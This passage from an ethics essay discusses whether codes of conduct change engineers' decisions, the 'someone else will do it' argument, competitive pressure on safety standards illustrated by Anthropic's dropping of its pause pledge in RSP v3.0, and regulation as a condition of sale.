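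Principles can also gain authority after they are written. Boden and colleagues report that the British principles became part of BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published AI principles that about fifty governments have signed up to, and Bryson regards these as largely the five British principles with some improvements. Szollosy (2017), in *EPSRC Principles of Robotics*, had judged that the British principles failed to endure because the drafters started from an inadequate understanding of their subject. If Bryson's comparison is fair, that verdict came too early, though companies are still free to ignore both the standard and the OECD principles.

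### Whether a code changes what engineers do

The ACM has authority over its members, and its code of ethics is supposed to be a basis for their decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether it is. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as a lead developer. They told about half of each group that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and told the rest that it rested on the ACM code, showing them a short version with a link to the full text.

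Everyone then read 11 short stories about dilemmas at work, many adapted from questions that programmers had posted online. In one, the developer could take data home on a personal hard drive or stay late at the office. For each story, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference to the answers to any story, among students or professionals. In the hard-drive story, for example, 5 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have taken the data home, compared with 6 of the 56 who did not see it.

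The result doesn't show that codes are useless. McNamara and colleagues note that they measured what people said they would do, that real dilemmas offer more than two options, and that a larger study might have found an effect. If a code improved one answer in ten, a study with about 50 professionals in each group would miss the effect roughly four times in five. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message. It couldn't test the effect of a code that people study for years and can lose their jobs for breaking. In a 2018 NC State press release, Murphy-Hill called it admirable of the ACM to maintain a code, and asked what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour.

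Other research is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments outside software in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two in which they didn't. Mittelstadt describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) which found that a code has an effect when an organisation builds it into its culture and enforces it, but no detectable effect merely by existing.

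Another finding from the ACM experiment may be more useful. One of the stories resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official inspection. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards was willing to write such software. The published counts imply that 12 of the other 44 students were willing, as were 42 of the 105 professionals. Perhaps people learn more from a vivid example than from a list of principles. But the researchers didn't randomly assign who had heard of the scandal, and students who follow the news may already be more cautious. The 19 students may also have refused mainly because they knew Volkswagen got caught.

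### If she refuses, somebody else will do it

An engineer who does take the standard seriously may conclude that it would be pointless to act on it. Her reasoning might go like this:

1. The reason to refuse to release an untested car is to prevent people from getting hurt.
2. If she refuses, a colleague will release it instead.
3. So her refusal will prevent nothing, and may cost her the job.
4. So she has no duty to refuse.

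Bernard Williams described a harder version of this case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down it will go to a man with no scruples, who will do the research faster. George's refusal would therefore make things slightly worse.

An engineer's refusal often has some chance of preventing harm, because replacing her takes time and her objection may make the managers reconsider. Suppose skipping the tests will lead to ten serious injuries, and her refusal has a one in twenty chance of making the company run the tests. Refusing then prevents half a serious injury on average. That is a real benefit, although she may find it small compared with losing her income. If she is more careful than her likely replacement, she may prevent more injuries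 by staying and arguing.

Preventing harm is also probably not the only reason to refuse. If you buy a stolen bicycle, the owner has a complaint against you that he wouldn't have if you had refused, even if you knew the next customer would have bought it instead. Williams thought that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and that a theory based only on results can't make sense of this.

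People who think that only results matter will reject that reply, and on their view George should probably take the job. Even on other views, other reasons can usually outweigh the duty not to contribute to a wrong. An engineer with children to feed may be justified in staying at a company whose tests are just not thorough enough. It is much harder to justify signing a statement that the tests took place when they didn't, because she would be lying to the regulator herself, even if somebody else might have signed it in her place.

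The argument from replacement also applies only to withholding work. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the emissions software but, as McNamara and colleagues note, didn't take their concerns to the authorities. Researchers have estimated that the extra pollution caused 59 early deaths in the United States. If one engineer had refused to write the code, another could have written it, but if one had told the regulator, the company couldn't have undone the disclosure by hiring a replacement.

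### A rule for the scrupulous

Companies similarly argue that if only the careful ones obey a standard, they may lose the market to those that don't, and the public may end up less safe.

Suppose two taxi companies each drive half of a city's 100 million miles. The careful company's cars cause 50 serious injuries per 100 million miles and the careless company's cause 90, so together they cause 70. The careful company's testing is slow and expensive, and the careless company is about to expand.

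| The careful company's choice | Its share of the miles | Its injury rate | Injuries in the city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its standard and lose customers | 10 percent | 50 | 86 |
| Test less and keep its customers | 50 percent | 60 | 75 |
| Copy its rival | 50 percent | 90 | 90 |

On these figures, the company does less harm overall by lowering its standard a little than by keeping it. But the argument would also justify more harm than its supporters would like, because the company could let its rate rise to nearly 82 and still claim that the city was better off than if it had lost its customers. The company itself estimates how many customers it would lose, and it profits from a high estimate. In practice, passengers might prefer the safer taxi. And a man injured because the company had cut its testing would have a complaint against it, even if fewer people were injured in total.

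Countries face the same problem. Prescott and Szollosy warn that unless the rules for robots are international, they may simply give an advantage to countries with fewer rules.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The AI company Anthropic has used this argument to explain why it withdrew a promise. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as AI systems helping people make biological weapons. The policy set levels of capability and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

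Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. The policy now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations for the industry. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused could no longer do safety research on advanced systems.

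In a post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It said that governments had moved slowly and that telling whether a model had crossed a threshold was harder than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't show that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high either. Some safeguards at the higher levels might be impossible for one company, and according to a RAND report it cited, the strictest standard of security against theft is currently out of reach. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also mentioned "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

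In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has essentially given up hard commitments and will instead release models when it finds its own arguments for doing so reasonable. He adds that it had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient.

A company that publishes a commitment to pause invites people to rely on it, though one might doubt that Anthropic's pledge was ever a promise, since the company had always said it would revise the policy. Some people may have taken jobs there because of the pledge, and some legislators may have felt less need to act. Normally the people who receive a promise can release the person who made it, but here the company released itself.

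Competition is a weak excuse for the change, because anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that an AI company would have competitors. A better defence is Anthropic's claim that its original plan depended on governments coordinating by the time the hardest requirements applied. Anthropic also announced the change openly, which was more honest than redefining the promise so that it could claim to have kept it. It writes that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

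The company concedes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while reckless ones race ahead, hasn't yet arisen. So it gave up the pledge before finding out what keeping it would lead to. Its argument also resembles the no-more-harm standard with competitors as the baseline, under which a company can become more dangerous whenever its competitors do.

The policy did some good while it lasted. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. This is the company's own account, but it fits the research on codes, since the policy made safeguards a condition of launching a product.

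In place of the pledge, Anthropic has promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases, and a list of safety goals on which it will publicly grade itself. It calls the goals "not hard commitments". Some other commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This condition avoids putting a careful company at a disadvantage, but the commitments may never take effect if every developer waits for another to act. Anthropic had issued three more versions of the policy by the end of May 2026, each with the changes marked, so outsiders can see the changes, though they can't prevent them.

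A promise that rivals make together deals with competition more directly. For example, the leading AI companies could all sign a voluntary accord to have an outside auditor check each company's safety controls, though no court could enforce the accord.

The accord could still morally bind the companies that signed it, because a public promise creates a moral duty if the people who make it intend others to rely on it. Companies that didn't sign would have no such duty. But a signatory that suspected its rivals of cheating would be tempted to cheat too, so the accord's value would depend heavily on how much the auditors could see and whether they published what they found.

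### When the principle becomes a condition of sale

A government can go further and keep a product off the market until it meets the standard, as Britain plans to do with self-driving cars. This answers most of the objections. The careless taxi company also has to run the night-time tests, so the careful one no longer loses customers by running them. If an engineer refuses to release an untested car, her replacement can't legally release it either. A legislature has the authority that the group of roboticists lacked. Officials also have to define "safe" clearly enough to turn an application down.

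A licence for engineers would work similarly. Mittelstadt suggests starting with the developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police. An engineer who could lose her licence would have a reason to refuse, one her manager would understand, and so would anyone the company hired to replace her.

The law has weaknesses of its own. A company can move its trials to a country with weaker requirements. Officials rely on the company for much of their information, and lawmakers may set the standard too low. Boddington also warns that if designers aim only to comply with existing law, they may neglect what we could learn from new machines about how the law should change. Müller thought that ethical principles should include some demands that nobody expects or wants to become law.

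Some decisions will therefore remain with the engineer. Suppose the regulator tests every car on a track with vans parked in six standard positions. The engineer knows that her team trained the software on those positions and that it does worse with others. The car passes, so the company is allowed to sell it. No rule requires her to mention the other positions, and perhaps nobody will ever ask about them.

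Volkswagen's cars passed their official inspections because programmers had written software that detected when a car was being inspected. Making a test a condition of sale gives a company more reason both to pass it honestly and to cheat. Britain's criminal penalties for hiding safety information should discourage cheating, but prosecutors first need to find out about it, and engineers are the people most likely to know.
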